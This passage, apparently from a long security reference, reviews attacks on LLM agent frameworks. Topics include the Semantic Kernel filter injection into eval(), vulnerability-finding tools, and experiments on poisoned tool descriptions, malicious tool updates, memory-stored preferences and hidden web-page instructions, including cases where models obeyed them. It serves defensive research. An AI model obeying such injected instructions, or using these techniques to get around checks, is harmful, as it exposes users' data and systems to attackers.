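2. The retriever adds the review to the model's input.
3. The model calls the search tool with that text as the city.
4. Before it compares any vectors, the search plugin narrows down the hotels with a filter. It builds the filter by inserting the city between quotation marks in a lambda, a short one-line Python function.
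5. A quotation mark in the city ends the string early, and the rest of the text becomes part of the function.
6. The framework checks the filter and passes it to eval(), which runs it on the agent's machine.

The researchers typed their prompt directly, and it made the agent start the calculator program on its host. This demonstrated only the steps from the tool call onwards. They say that any means of influencing the agent's input is enough, which would include a review, but their test does not show whether a particular model would obey instructions in one.

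Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen that someone might try to run code this way. Their validator parsed the filter into a syntax tree and accepted it only if it was a lambda and contained no names from a list of dangerous ones. The framework then ran the filter with Python's built-in functions removed.

The attack got past all of these defenses. Its code sat inside a valid lambda and used names that weren't on the blocklist but gave the same abilities as names that were. Removing the built-in functions didn't help, because every Python value is linked to its type, and code can follow such links to parts of the language that the developers thought they had removed. The validator also inspected only two kinds of syntax tree element, so it would have missed a forbidden name written in another notation, although Microsoft's attack didn't need this. A Python blocklist has to include every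 route to a dangerous function, and there are too many for anyone to list with confidence.

Version 1.39.4 has four layers of protection:

- The filter may contain only approved kinds of expression, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values.
- It may call only approved functions.
- It may not use the attributes that lead from a value to its class and from there to the rest of the language.
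- The only name it may mention is the lambda's own parameter, which here stands for a hotel record.

Three of the four layers are allowlists. The other, a ban on certain attributes, is still a blocklist, but an attacker now has to get past the allowlists as well.

Microsoft describes no change to the step that inserts the city into the filter. If the framework still inserts the value without escaping it, an attacker could add a comparison that satisfies all four rules and changes which records a search returns, but could not run commands this way. This hardly matters for hotels, but it could matter a great deal to a company that relies on the same kind of filter to keep one customer's documents from another, and such a company should test for it. A developer who writes a search function from scratch can avoid the problem by keeping the city as data and comparing it with each hotel's city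 in a fixed function, which doesn't need eval().

The flaw affected only applications that used the in-memory store behind the search plugin with its default filter. Upgrading fixes the flaw but doesn't show whether anyone exploited it earlier. Microsoft advises operators to check the period when they ran a vulnerable version for signs of exploitation, such as an agent process that started a command shell.

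### Should code distrust every argument a model chooses?

Microsoft concludes from this flaw and the exposed download helper that any tool parameter the model can influence "must be treated as attacker-controlled input". In its view, the model worked as designed in both cases by turning a request into a tool call, and the mistake was in the code that trusted the result.

The rule also means that taint analysis doesn't have to trace data through the model. An analyst can mark the tool function's parameters as the source, without working out which review or web page influenced them, and then follow the data through ordinary code to the sink.

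Most searches come from users who want a hotel, and checking the city doesn't block them because real cities pass. The check also takes little work. A well-trained model may refuse to pass on anything suspicious, but its refusals may not be reliable. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 flaws that they had already confirmed in agent applications. They attacked each flaw five times with the same payload, the part of an input that does the harm, and 18.2% of the 500 attempts worked. When they varied the payload's form, the rate rose to 88.6%. The second figure is high partly because they had chosen flaws that they knew they could trigger, but the gap still shows that a refusal often depends on how the payload is written. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, and newer models may behave differently.

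The rule is harder to apply to a tool whose purpose is to run commands. A coding agent's shell tool takes a command from the model by design, so the analysis will always flag it. No check can reliably separate good commands from bad ones, so the developer has to limit what the command can affect. Liu and colleagues found two paths to code execution in the agent program Auto-GPT but counted neither as a vulnerability because Auto-GPT ran the code in a separate container.

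### Tools that read the code

LLMSmith, built by Liu and colleagues, is among the earliest tools of its kind. They ran it on eleven Python frameworks, ranging from Auto-GPT, with about 159,000 GitHub stars, to Pandas-llm, with 18. LLMSmith works backwards from a function that runs code. It finds the files that mention that function, works out which function in those files calls it, and repeats the search for each caller until it reaches a function that application developers call directly.

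LLMSmith traces chains of function calls but not the data passed through them, so it does only part of a taint analysis. The researchers checked by hand whether user input could travel along each chain. Leaving out data tracking makes the tool fast. It found 51 chains in about 20 seconds, while PyCG, a general tool for mapping calls in Python programs, found 13 and had produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex after a day.

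The researchers then looked for deployed applications built on the vulnerable functions and tested 51 of them. Unlike ordinary software, a model asked to run a program may produce a plausible but made-up output without running it. The researchers therefore first set tasks such as computing the hash of a random string, which a model can hardly get right without running code. They successfully attacked 17 of the applications, 16 by running code and one through a database query.

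Later surveys report different totals for this study. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, apparently from an early version, since its figures for the applications are the same. Dehghantanha gives 19 in eleven frameworks. The version Liu and colleagues presented at a 2024 conference has 20 in eleven frameworks, of which 19 allow code execution and one lets an attacker read and write files.

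*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) follows data, but only within a single function. It treats a function's parameters, a model's replies and the contents of web requests as sources, which is close to Microsoft's rule. It gives each finding a confidence score that starts at 0.90 inside a tool function and 0.55 elsewhere, and it hides findings that end up below 0.30.

If Agent Audit recognizes a sanitizer on the path, it multiplies the score by 0.20. A tool function's score then drops from 0.90 to 0.18, so a single recognized check hides the finding unless another adjustment raises the score. One of the recognized checks is isinstance(), which tests a value's type. This is enough if the tool expects a number, but not if it expects a city, because unsafe text also passes the check. Semantic Kernel's validator was much stricter than a type check, and it still failed. Agent Audit might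 also have missed that flaw because Semantic Kernel apparently built the filter in one function and ran it in another.

### Tools that run the agent

A fuzzer runs a program with many generated inputs and watches for a particular kind of failure. AgentFuzz, presented at USENIX Security 2025, applies this to agents. It extracts call chains that lead to dangerous functions (sinks), then uses a language model to write and revise messages intended to make the agent follow those chains. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentFuzz as limited to flaws that a single prompt can trigger.

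Some paths need several tools. An agent that is looking for a bug fix may search the web, download a file, save it and run it. Each action makes sense for the task, but together they let the author of a web page run code. ChainFuzzer looks for paths of this kind. Wu and colleagues selected 20 open-source applications from the top search results on GitHub, all with at least 2,000 stars and several tools. LangChain, LlamaIndex and Langflow were among them. The search has four stages:

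1. ChainFuzzer reads the code of each tool and keeps those whose inputs can reach a sink. This left 199 of 998 tools.
2. It works backwards to find tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or by saving a file or database record that a later tool reads. A language model discards combinations that no realistic task would need.
3. It writes a prompt that asks the agent to use the tools in the right order. When the agent does something else, ChainFuzzer compares the record of the run with the plan and repairs the prompt, until the agent succeeds five times in a row.
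4. It puts a payload into the user's message or into content that a tool reads, and changes the payload's form if the model refuses.

The third stage shows that ordinary testing works poorly for agents. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the whole chain in 27% of runs with the first version of the prompt and in 95% with the repaired version. Without the repairs, a tester might mistake the agent's failure to complete a chain for evidence of safety.

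AgentLens, the tool by Lv and colleagues, starts from a map of an agent's components and how they call each other. The map also records suspected weaknesses and the agent's own defences, such as approval steps. The suspected weaknesses come from public vulnerability databases and from a scan of the source code by the coding agent Claude Code. AgentLens searches the map for paths from a point where outside input enters to a sensitive operation. A language model then writes a test for each path and spreads it over up to five turns of conversation, because some operations only become available once a task is under way. The researchers chose five coding agents, each with more than 24,000 GitHub stars: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code.

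### What the counts are worth

| Tool | Targets | Findings | Confirmation from outside the research team | Errors and failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 11 frameworks | 20 flaws | Developers confirmed 17, and 13 have CVE identifiers | 7 of 51 call chains did not lead to arbitrary code execution |
| Agent Audit | 22 samples with 42 known flaws | 40 of the 42 | None needed, since the flaws were known | 6 false positives |
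| ChainFuzzer | 20 applications | 365 flaws in 19 of them | None reported | 17 of 200 sampled tool chains contained a wrong link |
| AgentLens | 5 coding agents | 44 flaws | 12 have CVE identifiers | 26 of 70 suspected paths did not yield a confirmed flaw |

ChainFuzzer reports by far the most findings, but its confirmation is the weakest. For command injection (121 of its 365 findings), it counts a test as successful once a value influenced by the payload reaches the function that runs commands. For the other types, it also checks for an effect or, for SSRF, a request to an internal address. Ying and colleagues log a call to a dangerous function separately from its effect, because the call may fail or a later control may block it. By their definitions, some of the 121 might be attempts rather than completed attacks.

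In 225 of the 365 cases, the payload came from the user. Such a flaw is serious in a service that strangers can log into, but much less so in a program on the user's own laptop, where the user can run commands anyway. In the other 140 cases, the payload was in outside content, but the user's prompt had told the agent which tools to use and in what order. Those tests show that harmful content can pass along a chain of tools if the user asks for a suitable task, but not that the content could have started the chain by itself.

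Lv and colleagues had experts review each AgentLens finding, but what they count as a vulnerability is sometimes debatable. In CVE-2026-10177, a project's README file gives the address of a cloud server's metadata service and presents it as internal documentation. Aider fetches the address without checking where it leads, but the tester's instructions also asked for the fetch, and Aider asks the user for confirmation before it fetches anything. An attacker who controls only the README would need the user to request the fetch and then confirm it. Another of the twelve CVEs concerns a user who asks MetaGPT to read files outside its workspace. A CVE identifier doesn't establish that such cases are vulnerabilities, because a numbering authority needs only reasonable evidence of a flaw to assign one.

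The false-positive figures measure different things, so one can't be substituted for another. LLMSmith's seven false positives are code paths that turned out to be harmless, some because an outsider couldn't control the argument to the dangerous function. ChainFuzzer's 17 errors concern the links between tools, and Wu and colleagues give no error rate for the vulnerabilities themselves. A path that AgentLens failed to confirm might be safe or might need a better test.

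Agent Audit's result comes from a benchmark that its developers built. Of the 42 flaws in it, 12 are exposed credentials and 10 are unsafe MCP settings. Semgrep, a general code scanner, found 10 flaws in total, including one of the credentials and none of the MCP problems. The comparison mostly shows that Agent Audit looks for more kinds of problem, which doesn't make it better at finding the kinds both tools look for. The figures for Bandit, another scanner, add up to 37 flaws, not 42, so its recall isn't directly comparable.

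When Lv and colleagues ran three of the tools on Langflow and Aider, the results looked quite different:

| Tool | Validated flaws in Langflow | Validated flaws in Aider |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 3 | 0 |
| Agent Audit | 0 | 3 |
| AgentLens | 11 | 8 |

Agent Audit raised many false alarms on Aider, and on Langflow it reported dummy keys in test files as leaked credentials. AgentFuzz found 171 call chains in Aider. After the researchers removed irrelevant chains, it produced 30 test messages from the rest, none of which reached a sink. The developers of AgentLens ran this comparison and judged the findings themselves, a weakness it shares with Agent Audit's comparison. It is still more useful than a benchmark of short samples, because Langflow and Aider are real programs that none of the three teams wrote.

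It is even harder to establish how many flaws the tools miss, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these programs. To estimate this, Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on 20 publicly known vulnerabilities in another agent, OpenClaw, and it found 15. AgentLens uses Claude Opus 4.6, which might have seen the public reports in training. But the model alone found none of the vulnerabilities in one run and two in each of two others, so memory probably explains little of the result. The 20 vulnerabilities may be easier to find than average, since people had already found them.

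The counts also depend on the model inside the agent and on the test method. Without varying its payloads, ChainFuzzer confirmed 132 flaws instead of 365 in the same code. Switching to a model that refuses more often could also lower the count, even if the developer fixed nothing. Comparing counts before and after a patch is a more reliable test of the patch when the model and test method stay the same.

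### Coverage of registration and provider conversion

A taint analysis can find only paths to the sinks on its list, which are mostly functions that run code. LLMSmith's 20 findings include 19 cases of code execution. ChainFuzzer looks for five types of flaw. Three involve running commands, code or templates, and they account for 223 of its 365 findings (61%). The other two involve SSRF and database queries. ChainFuzzer doesn't look for unsafe deserialization, although Shifat and colleagues found it in as many advisories as command injection.

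None of the papers reports a test on the flaws in the earlier case reports. The assessments below are this reference's own estimates of whether the tools would have found those flaws, based on their published sink lists and targets.

| Case | Where the outside input ends up | Would the tools have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow's tool server settings | The command that starts a process | Not LLMSmith or ChainFuzzer, which look for paths through a model or a tool. Possibly AgentLens |
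| LangChain's saved objects | A loader that builds classes | Unlikely, because the lists of sinks name no such loader |
| LangSmith's shared prompts | The address of a model client | Unlikely, because a client's settings aren't on the lists |
| Pydantic AI's attachments | A function that downloads a file | ChainFuzzer has the right sink but searches only the code of tools, and this download happens during provider conversion |
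| vLLM's tool call parser | eval() | The sink is on most lists, but none of the studies examined a model server |
| Semantic Kernel's download helper | A function that writes a file | AgentLens includes file operations. ChainFuzzer treats them only as links between tools |

Agent Audit covers tool registration best. It reads nine formats of MCP settings as structured data and flags unverified servers, overly broad file access and missing sandboxes. Other rules look for instructions hidden in tool descriptions, similar tool names on different servers and definitions that have changed since an earlier scan. Its rules for MCP settings produced all six of its false positives on the benchmark.

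Agent Audit can also connect to a server over STDIO and examine its tools without calling any of them. But connecting this way starts the server's program, which could itself cause harm, so an operator should inspect an unknown server inside a sandbox.

Provider conversion gets almost no attention. A team could cover part of it with CodeQL, a general analysis tool that tracks data across functions and supports custom queries. Those queries would add the framework's important sinks: the address and headers of a model client, the function that downloads attachments, the loader for saved objects and the command that starts a tool server. Taint analysis should handle these as well as it handles eval(), since they are ordinary function arguments and settings.

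Data-flow analysis is less suited to flaws caused by a developer's wrong decision than to those caused by a value reaching the wrong place. One example is the label that turned Semantic Kernel's download helper into a tool. An analysis could report that a model-chosen path reaches a file-writing function, but the same report would be correct for a tool the developer meant to offer. Schema translation is similarly difficult to check. If a converter drops the 100-euro limit from the refund tool, the flaw is a missing restriction, so there is no data flow to trace. A developer can test for this by converting each tool's schema and checking that the framework still enforces its limits, for example by refusing a refund of 101 euros.

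## Controlled experiments on tool descriptions, updates, retrieved text and memory

Program analysis can't measure how often an attack works, so researchers run an agent many times with a particular outside input and compare the results with runs in which that input is different or absent. Most of these attacks work only if the model follows an instruction, but an attack through a tool update doesn't require this.

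### A tool update that keeps the old permission

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, tested what happens when a tool that an agent already trusts gets new code. They used Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. They call these frameworks, although most are ready-made coding agents rather than libraries like LangChain. Each test had four steps:

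1. The agent accepts a harmless tool that tidies up Markdown text.
2. The researchers replace the tool's code through the agent's normal way of reloading tools. The name, description and parameter schema stay the same.
3. A user asks the agent to clean up a text.
4. The new code returns the cleaned text and also does something the user didn't ask for.

The extra action was sending a file of fake credentials to a test server, placing an order through a test API, or overwriting a research note. An attack counted as successful only if the server, the order system or the note showed the effect. For each agent and each action, the researchers ran five rounds of 20 tasks with the model GLM-5.3-Flash. The attack worked in all but two of the 2,100 tasks, and users still got the correct text 99.6% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a lower success rate, 97.6%, perhaps because it averages in experiments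 with other models and tools.

For comparison, the researchers also tested an update that changed the tool's description to tell the model to perform the extra action with a separate call. This worked in only 20.2% of tasks. It required the model to follow the new instruction and write the right call, whereas the code change only required the model to use the tool for its normal purpose. The model never receives a tool's code, so its safety training can't help against a code change.

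A rate near 100% is not very surprising, because the experiment assumes that the attacker controls the tool's releases, and a program runs whatever code it contains. The more important finding is that all seven agents let permission granted to the old code carry over to the new code. In some tests Gemini CLI and Codex CLI asked for confirmation of each call, and the test software gave it. A real user would have had no reason to refuse, because the request was about cleaning a text. Kan and colleagues conclude that a permission should cover only the exact code that someone examined.

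In another comparison, the researchers submitted the malicious code at installation, and an automatic code reviewer blocked it in all 105 rounds. The researchers had added the reviewer themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the agents normally screen new tools.

The choice of model made little difference. With Qwen-3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the credential theft still worked in 80% to 100% of tasks, depending on the agent. In a test with a tool for CSV statistics, 33 attacks failed only because the model passed badly formed data and the tool stopped before doing anything.

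### Instructions in tool descriptions

*MCPTox* (2025) was an early large test of malicious instructions in the descriptions that a tool server supplies at registration. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), it contains 1,348 attacks built on 45 real MCP servers and 353 real tools, and its developers tried them on 20 agent set-ups. The highest success rate was 72.8%, but an attack counted as successful once the model produced the requested tool call, even if the call never ran. The developers also found that attacks written for tool results succeeded much less often when moved into descriptions, so a success rate measured for one kind of input shouldn't be used as an estimate for another.

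In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) let the tools run. Their agent had access to a folder containing a planted secret and was connected to two MCP servers, a legitimate one with file and web tools and a malicious one. A user then made a harmless request. The 45 attack scenarios, 18 models and 12 set-ups gave 9,720 combinations. Eleven set-ups used frameworks, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel, and the twelfth used the OpenAI API without one, for comparison.

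Leaving out errors and skipped combinations, the attack succeeded in 22.9% of cases, or 2,113. That figure covers three rather different outcomes:

- In 255 cases, the secret reached the attacker's test server.
- In 487 cases, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret.
- In 1,371 cases, the agent made a forbidden call or read a forbidden file, but nothing reached the server.

Confirmed theft of the secret therefore occurred in 2.8% of the scored cases. This figure probably understates the danger, because 1,067 of the calls in the last group went to tools on the malicious server, which only recorded them. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the calls contained.

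The rate depended mostly on the model. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the instruction as a prompt injection but still made the call.

According to *Weighing the Envelope*, *MCPTox* found that more capable models were often easier to exploit, but Shaikh and Montaruli found no such pattern. The newest Claude models resisted far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.5%), while Mistral Large 3 (43.7%) did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2 (21.6%). Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that how much safety training a company does matters more than a model's size or age.

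### What the framework adds

In nine of the twelve set-ups, the success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1%. The rate was 25.3% without a framework, about the same as with LangChain (24.2%) and Semantic Kernel (23.7%). Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found that all eleven pass tool descriptions to the model without checking them.

The other three set-ups differed for reasons unrelated to any deliberate defence:

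- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register two tools with the same name. This stopped 250 attacks before the model received any input. Without those cases its rate would be 25.0%, like the others.
- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls, although the model still asked for them.
- smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as Python code, which apparently makes the attacks more effective.

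The comparison isn't entirely fair to LangChain, LlamaIndex and three other frameworks. Their adapters would have failed or dropped one of the tools when two servers offered tools with the same name. To keep the tests running, the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious tool. Some of these frameworks might otherwise have blocked attacks as Pydantic AI did.

Averaging over 18 models also hides differences between frameworks. The gap between the highest and lowest of the nine similar set-ups was typically about 10 percentage points for a single model, and 36.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. Kan and colleagues found an even larger gap when they changed only the tool's description. With the same model, Claude Code performed extra actions in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none, although both passed the new instruction to the model. The researchers suspect that the agents'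 own prompts caused the difference.

*Weighing the Envelope* cites another study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety results. Both findings can be true if a framework's wording helps an attack on one model and hinders it on another, and the effects cancel out on average. Developers therefore need to test the specific combination of framework and model they use.

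In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of weakness more clearly. They tested attacks on WebMCP, a protocol through which websites offer tools to AI agents, and assumed that the attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising script. In one attack, the script registered a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name before the legitimate one could register. In another, it added a tool described as a required step. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker.

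| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a legitimate tool's name | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading description | 72% | 75% | 78% | 38% | 62% |

Taking the tool's name worked every time because the model could no longer choose the legitimate tool, a problem that a better model can't correct. The misleading description worked less well on the newer Claude model but slightly better on the newer GPT model. It was harder for a user to notice because the agent still finished the original task in 81% of runs with the three newer models, compared with 17% when the attacker had taken the tool's name. These rates come from a simulated version of WebMCP with four tasks and may differ in a real browser.

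### Stored memory that changes later tool choice

Many agents save facts and preferences from one conversation and add them to the model's input in later ones. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stored instruction could change which tools an agent uses. They chose 36 real tools from each of LangChain and LlamaIndex, and gave each tool a "safe" and a "risky" version. The models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

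The researchers first had the agent store a preference for the risky version. They then cleared the conversation, so that only the stored memory could affect the next task, and gave the agent an ordinary request. The agent called the risky tool, which counted as a successful attack, in 97.2% to 100% of trials, depending on the framework and model. It never called the risky tool in control runs with no stored preference or with a preference for the safe version.

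A second test used tasks whose steps had a required order, such as checking a payment before making it. A stored preference for a faster procedure broke that order in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials, again compared with 0% in the controls.

The stored preference still worked after more than 30 rounds of other conversation. With 100 harmless records added to the memory, the attack still succeeded at least 91.7% of the time. When a user told the agent to use safe tools, it later went back to the risky ones because the old record was still in memory. Summarizing the conversation before saving it helped more, since the harmful preference survived the summary in only 61% to 64% of trials, but whenever it survived, the attack worked.

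These rates look worse than they are, for two reasons. First, the agent's basic prompt included an instruction to follow the user's stored preferences. The attack still worked in at least 94.4% of trials when the researchers removed a sentence that gave those preferences priority, but the basic instruction apparently remained. Second, the harmful preference arrived as a direct request from the user, which affects only that user if each user has a separate memory. A trust boundary fails when users share a memory, or when a hotel review can make the travel assistant save a preference on a traveller's behalf. Xu and colleagues include outside content in their description of the threat, but these tests don't measure how often it would get into memory.

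The harm also depends partly on labels, because the risky tools were copies that did the same job under a different name, with a description marking them as risky. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns of a related problem in security tests of MCP agents, where a test condition's label partly defines the outcome. The memory experiment shows that stored text can override a developer's preference between two tools, but not that anyone would lose data or money as a result.

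### Instructions hidden in a web page

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues report a much smaller experiment on retrieved text in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026). They built a LangGraph agent that could read web pages and asked it to summarize one containing an invisible instruction. One version of the instruction told the agent to change its behavior, and the other told it to take on a new role. They ran each test 50 times.

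| System prompt | Changed behaviour | Took on a new role |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90% | 98% |
| Lists what the agent must not do | 100% | 94% |
| Adds a specific step for responding | 4% | 0% |
| Warns the agent to expect attacks | 64% | 64% |
| Defines the agent's role strictly | 0% | 36% |

This shows that hidden text could change this agent's answers, and that the wording of the system prompt made a large difference. The harmful effect was a strange summary, not a tool call. The paper doesn't name the model, and the researchers didn't test the same pages with another framework, so the rates can't show whether LangGraph is more or less vulnerable than its competitors.

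Another of their tests used PALChain, an experimental LangChain component that writes and runs programs. In four of five runs, it read a forbidden file at a user's request after a filter had classified the request as safe. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The instruction came from the user, so the test is not evidence about retrieved text.

### Which results will last

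The findings here about how a framework handles data stay true until someone changes the framework's code or settings, but those about how a model responds can stop being true when a new model is used.

| Finding | Mainly depends on | Would a better model fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| New tool code runs under an old permission | The agent program | No |
| Tool descriptions reach the model unchecked | The framework | No, but the model may ignore the instructions |
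| A malicious tool takes a legitimate tool's name | The rules for registering tools | No |
| Stored preferences return in later conversations | The application's memory code | No, but the model may ignore them |
| The agent obeys a malicious description | The model and the framework's prompts | Possibly |
| Hidden text changes the agent's summary | The model and the system prompt | Possibly |

A model can also change while keeping the same name. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests over three days in July 2026 and warn that eight of their 18 model identifiers don't specify a dated version, so someone who repeats the experiment later could unknowingly test different models. Their code review is easier to repeat because anyone can open the same version of a framework and check whether it passes tool descriptions through.

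### From the laboratory to a deployed system

The experiments start with many of the conditions for an attack in place, so none of these rates is the probability that a company will suffer one. Before testing, Shaikh and Montaruli connected the malicious server, placed a secret within the agent's reach and gave the agent a tool that could send it. In a real company, an administrator might never install that server, the agent might have no access to secrets, or a user might refuse a suspicious call.

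The rates can also be too low for a determined attacker. Shaikh and Montaruli's 22.9% is an average over 45 scenarios, including text hidden in unusual characters, which never worked. Instructions in another language, presented as a compliance requirement, worked 66.0% of the time. An attacker would choose the better method and could try it more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts works is

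1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts, but attempts are often not independent. In several of Kan and colleagues' tests of changed descriptions, the attack worked in every task of one round and in none of the other four rounds, so a hundred such tasks provide little more evidence than five would.

Small changes to a test can affect the results as much as the choice of model. Lee and colleagues tested a label that declares a tool read-only, which makes it seem safe. With this label, agents called the malicious tool in an average of 87% of runs in one experiment, but only 6% in another that used a different tool name and a wider range of tasks. Results also depend on how researchers define success. When Kan and colleagues used a changed description to make agents overwrite the research note, the agents changed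 the file in 42.4% of tasks but wrote the attacker's exact text in only 14.4%. The researchers counted only the exact matches as successes, though the note's owner would have lost its contents in either case.

### How little research covers tools and code

Few of the 85 papers reviewed by Hossain and colleagues concern attacks on tools or code, which suggests that experiments like these are a small part of the field. When the reviewers classified the papers by type of agent, only three (3.5%) were about agents that run code, and 12% were about agents that use tools. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1.

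The reviewers assigned each paper to one main type of vulnerability, which may hide some relevant work. They would probably have classified an experiment on malicious tool descriptions as prompt injection, even if it ended in a harmful tool call. One reviewer classified most of the papers, but a second checked 15 and agreed on the vulnerability type in 94% of cases, so careless sorting is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

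Most of the experiments described here are from 2026, after the review's cut-off, so the share of research on tools and code may have risen since. The reviewers also scored the papers for quality from 0 to 5. Clarity about the attacker's abilities had the highest average, 4.1, and applicability to real systems had the lowest, 2.9.

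## Observation of exposed servers and recorded attacks

Experiments can't show how many real systems an attacker could reach, or whether anyone has attacked them. Security companies estimate the first by counting software on the internet. To study the second, they run decoy servers and record what happens. News reports often merge the resulting figures, although they measure four different things:

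- downloads of a package
- servers that answer from the internet
- servers on which someone has shown that an attack works
- servers that attackers have broken into

Downloads say the least about risk, because automated builds and repeat installations inflate them.

### What OX Security counted

The most widely circulated figures for the flaw in how MCP clients launch STDIO servers come from OX Security, and most of them appear in its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*.

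| Figure | How OX obtained it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 150 million downloads | No method given | Package downloads |
| Over 7,000 public servers | A scan of public internet addresses | Reachable servers |
| Up to 200,000 vulnerable instances | An extrapolation from the 7,000 | An estimate, with no servers observed beyond the 7,000 |
| Over 915 Langflow instances | A search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines | Reachable servers |
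| Six production platforms | OX ran its own commands on them | Systems shown to be vulnerable |
| Nine of eleven registries | OX submitted a test entry | How registries screen new entries |

None of these figures counts an attack by anyone other than OX.

According to VentureBeat, OX extrapolated the 200,000 from the servers it found on public addresses. That estimate implies about 28 hidden instances for each one OX could see. An instance behind a company's firewall is usually harder to attack than a public one, although the GPT Researcher case shows that a web page in a user's browser can sometimes reach it.

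VentureBeat describes the 7,000 servers as having STDIO active, but STDIO opens no network port, so an internet scan can't detect it directly. The scan presumably found the web interfaces of products that support STDIO. Whether a stranger can change the settings on one of those servers depends on its version and login rules. OX Security doesn't account for either in its advisory and treats any server with a public interface as vulnerable.

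In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, a survey by the security company Intruder, Marr counted more than 300 Langflow instances on the internet, of which 25 had no authentication. Of more than 2,650 Flowise instances, 92 exposed their workflows, prompts and integrations. These shares, at most about 8% and 3.5%, underestimate how many instances are vulnerable, because attackers can exploit several Langflow flaws without logging in, even where the operator requires a login.

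The number of reachable Langflow servers is uncertain. OX Security found 915 on Shodan, and Marr counted about a third as many. A headline on thenote.app, a site that summarizes articles, puts the number at 7,000. OX gives the same figure for all public MCP servers, and it's unclear whether the match is a coincidence or a mix-up.

OX's figures have also changed as they have been repeated, partly in OX's own marketing. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* changes "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances" to "200K+ exposed servers", so an upper estimate of vulnerable instances becomes a minimum count of exposed servers. The same page gives the number of downloads as both 50 million and 150 million. *How the OX Security Audit Exposed 7,000 Plus MCP Servers* (Wondrasek, 2026) also describes the 200,000 instances as exposed and counts 14 CVEs, whereas OX's own table has ten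 rows and nine different identifiers, because Bisheng and Jaaz share one.

The attacks on the six production platforms are the strongest evidence in the table because OX's commands ran on live systems with paying customers. But OX chose the platforms and studied how each one connected to MCP servers before attacking it, so the results don't show what share of the other 7,000 servers is vulnerable.

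### Registries and the search for malicious tools

A registry is a catalogue where developers find MCP servers to install. OX submitted its own malicious entry to eleven registries, and nine accepted it. OX describes those nine as "poisoned", but the test doesn't show that criminals had published malicious entries or that a user installed one.

*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) warns that an attacker can submit a server with a name close to a legitimate one's. One registry, mcp.so, may leak server owners' tokens, which would let an attacker add malicious content to a harmless server. Registries also link to code on GitHub, and if a server's owner deletes or renames their account, an attacker can claim the old name and put another server at the same address. Leaked tokens and reclaimed accounts are the more serious problems for the travel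 assistant, because its operator may have reviewed the hotel server months earlier and have no reason to check it again.

Northecho used a scanner to check 1,139 MCP servers for malicious instructions hidden in tool descriptions and parameter schemas. The scanner flagged seven. Northecho checked all seven by hand and confirmed none as malicious. It explains five of them: two security tools that contained the phrases they search for, a test file, a program that used an injected instruction to protect its own model, and a harmless parameter description.

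If the servers were a random sample and the scanner recognized every malicious description, the true share with malicious descriptions would probably be below 3/1,139, or about 0.26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Neither condition is certain. Rules that look for known phrases can miss instructions worded differently, and a server can change its descriptions after the scan. Still, the result suggests that malicious descriptions are not yet common.

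### Recorded attacks on Langflow

Langflow has by far the longest record of attacks among the frameworks covered here. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, runs real, vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by VulnCheck researchers Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, lists twelve Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited, eleven of which joined VulnCheck's list between January and August 2026. CVE-2026-0768 became the thirteenth at the end of August. By the paper's dates, six of the original twelve are also in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue.

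| What attackers used | Exploited flaws | In CISA's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution without a login | CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-33017, CVE-2026-9198, CVE-2026-0768, CVE-2026-0769 | The first three |
| Code execution, login requirement not given in the list | CVE-2026-0770, CVE-2024-37014 | CVE-2026-0770 |
| Missing or weak access checks | CVE-2026-21445, CVE-2025-34291, CVE-2026-55255 | The last two |
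| A file path | CVE-2026-5027, CVE-2026-33497 | Neither |
| Exposed information | CVE-2026-55450 | No |
| Tool server settings | None | None |

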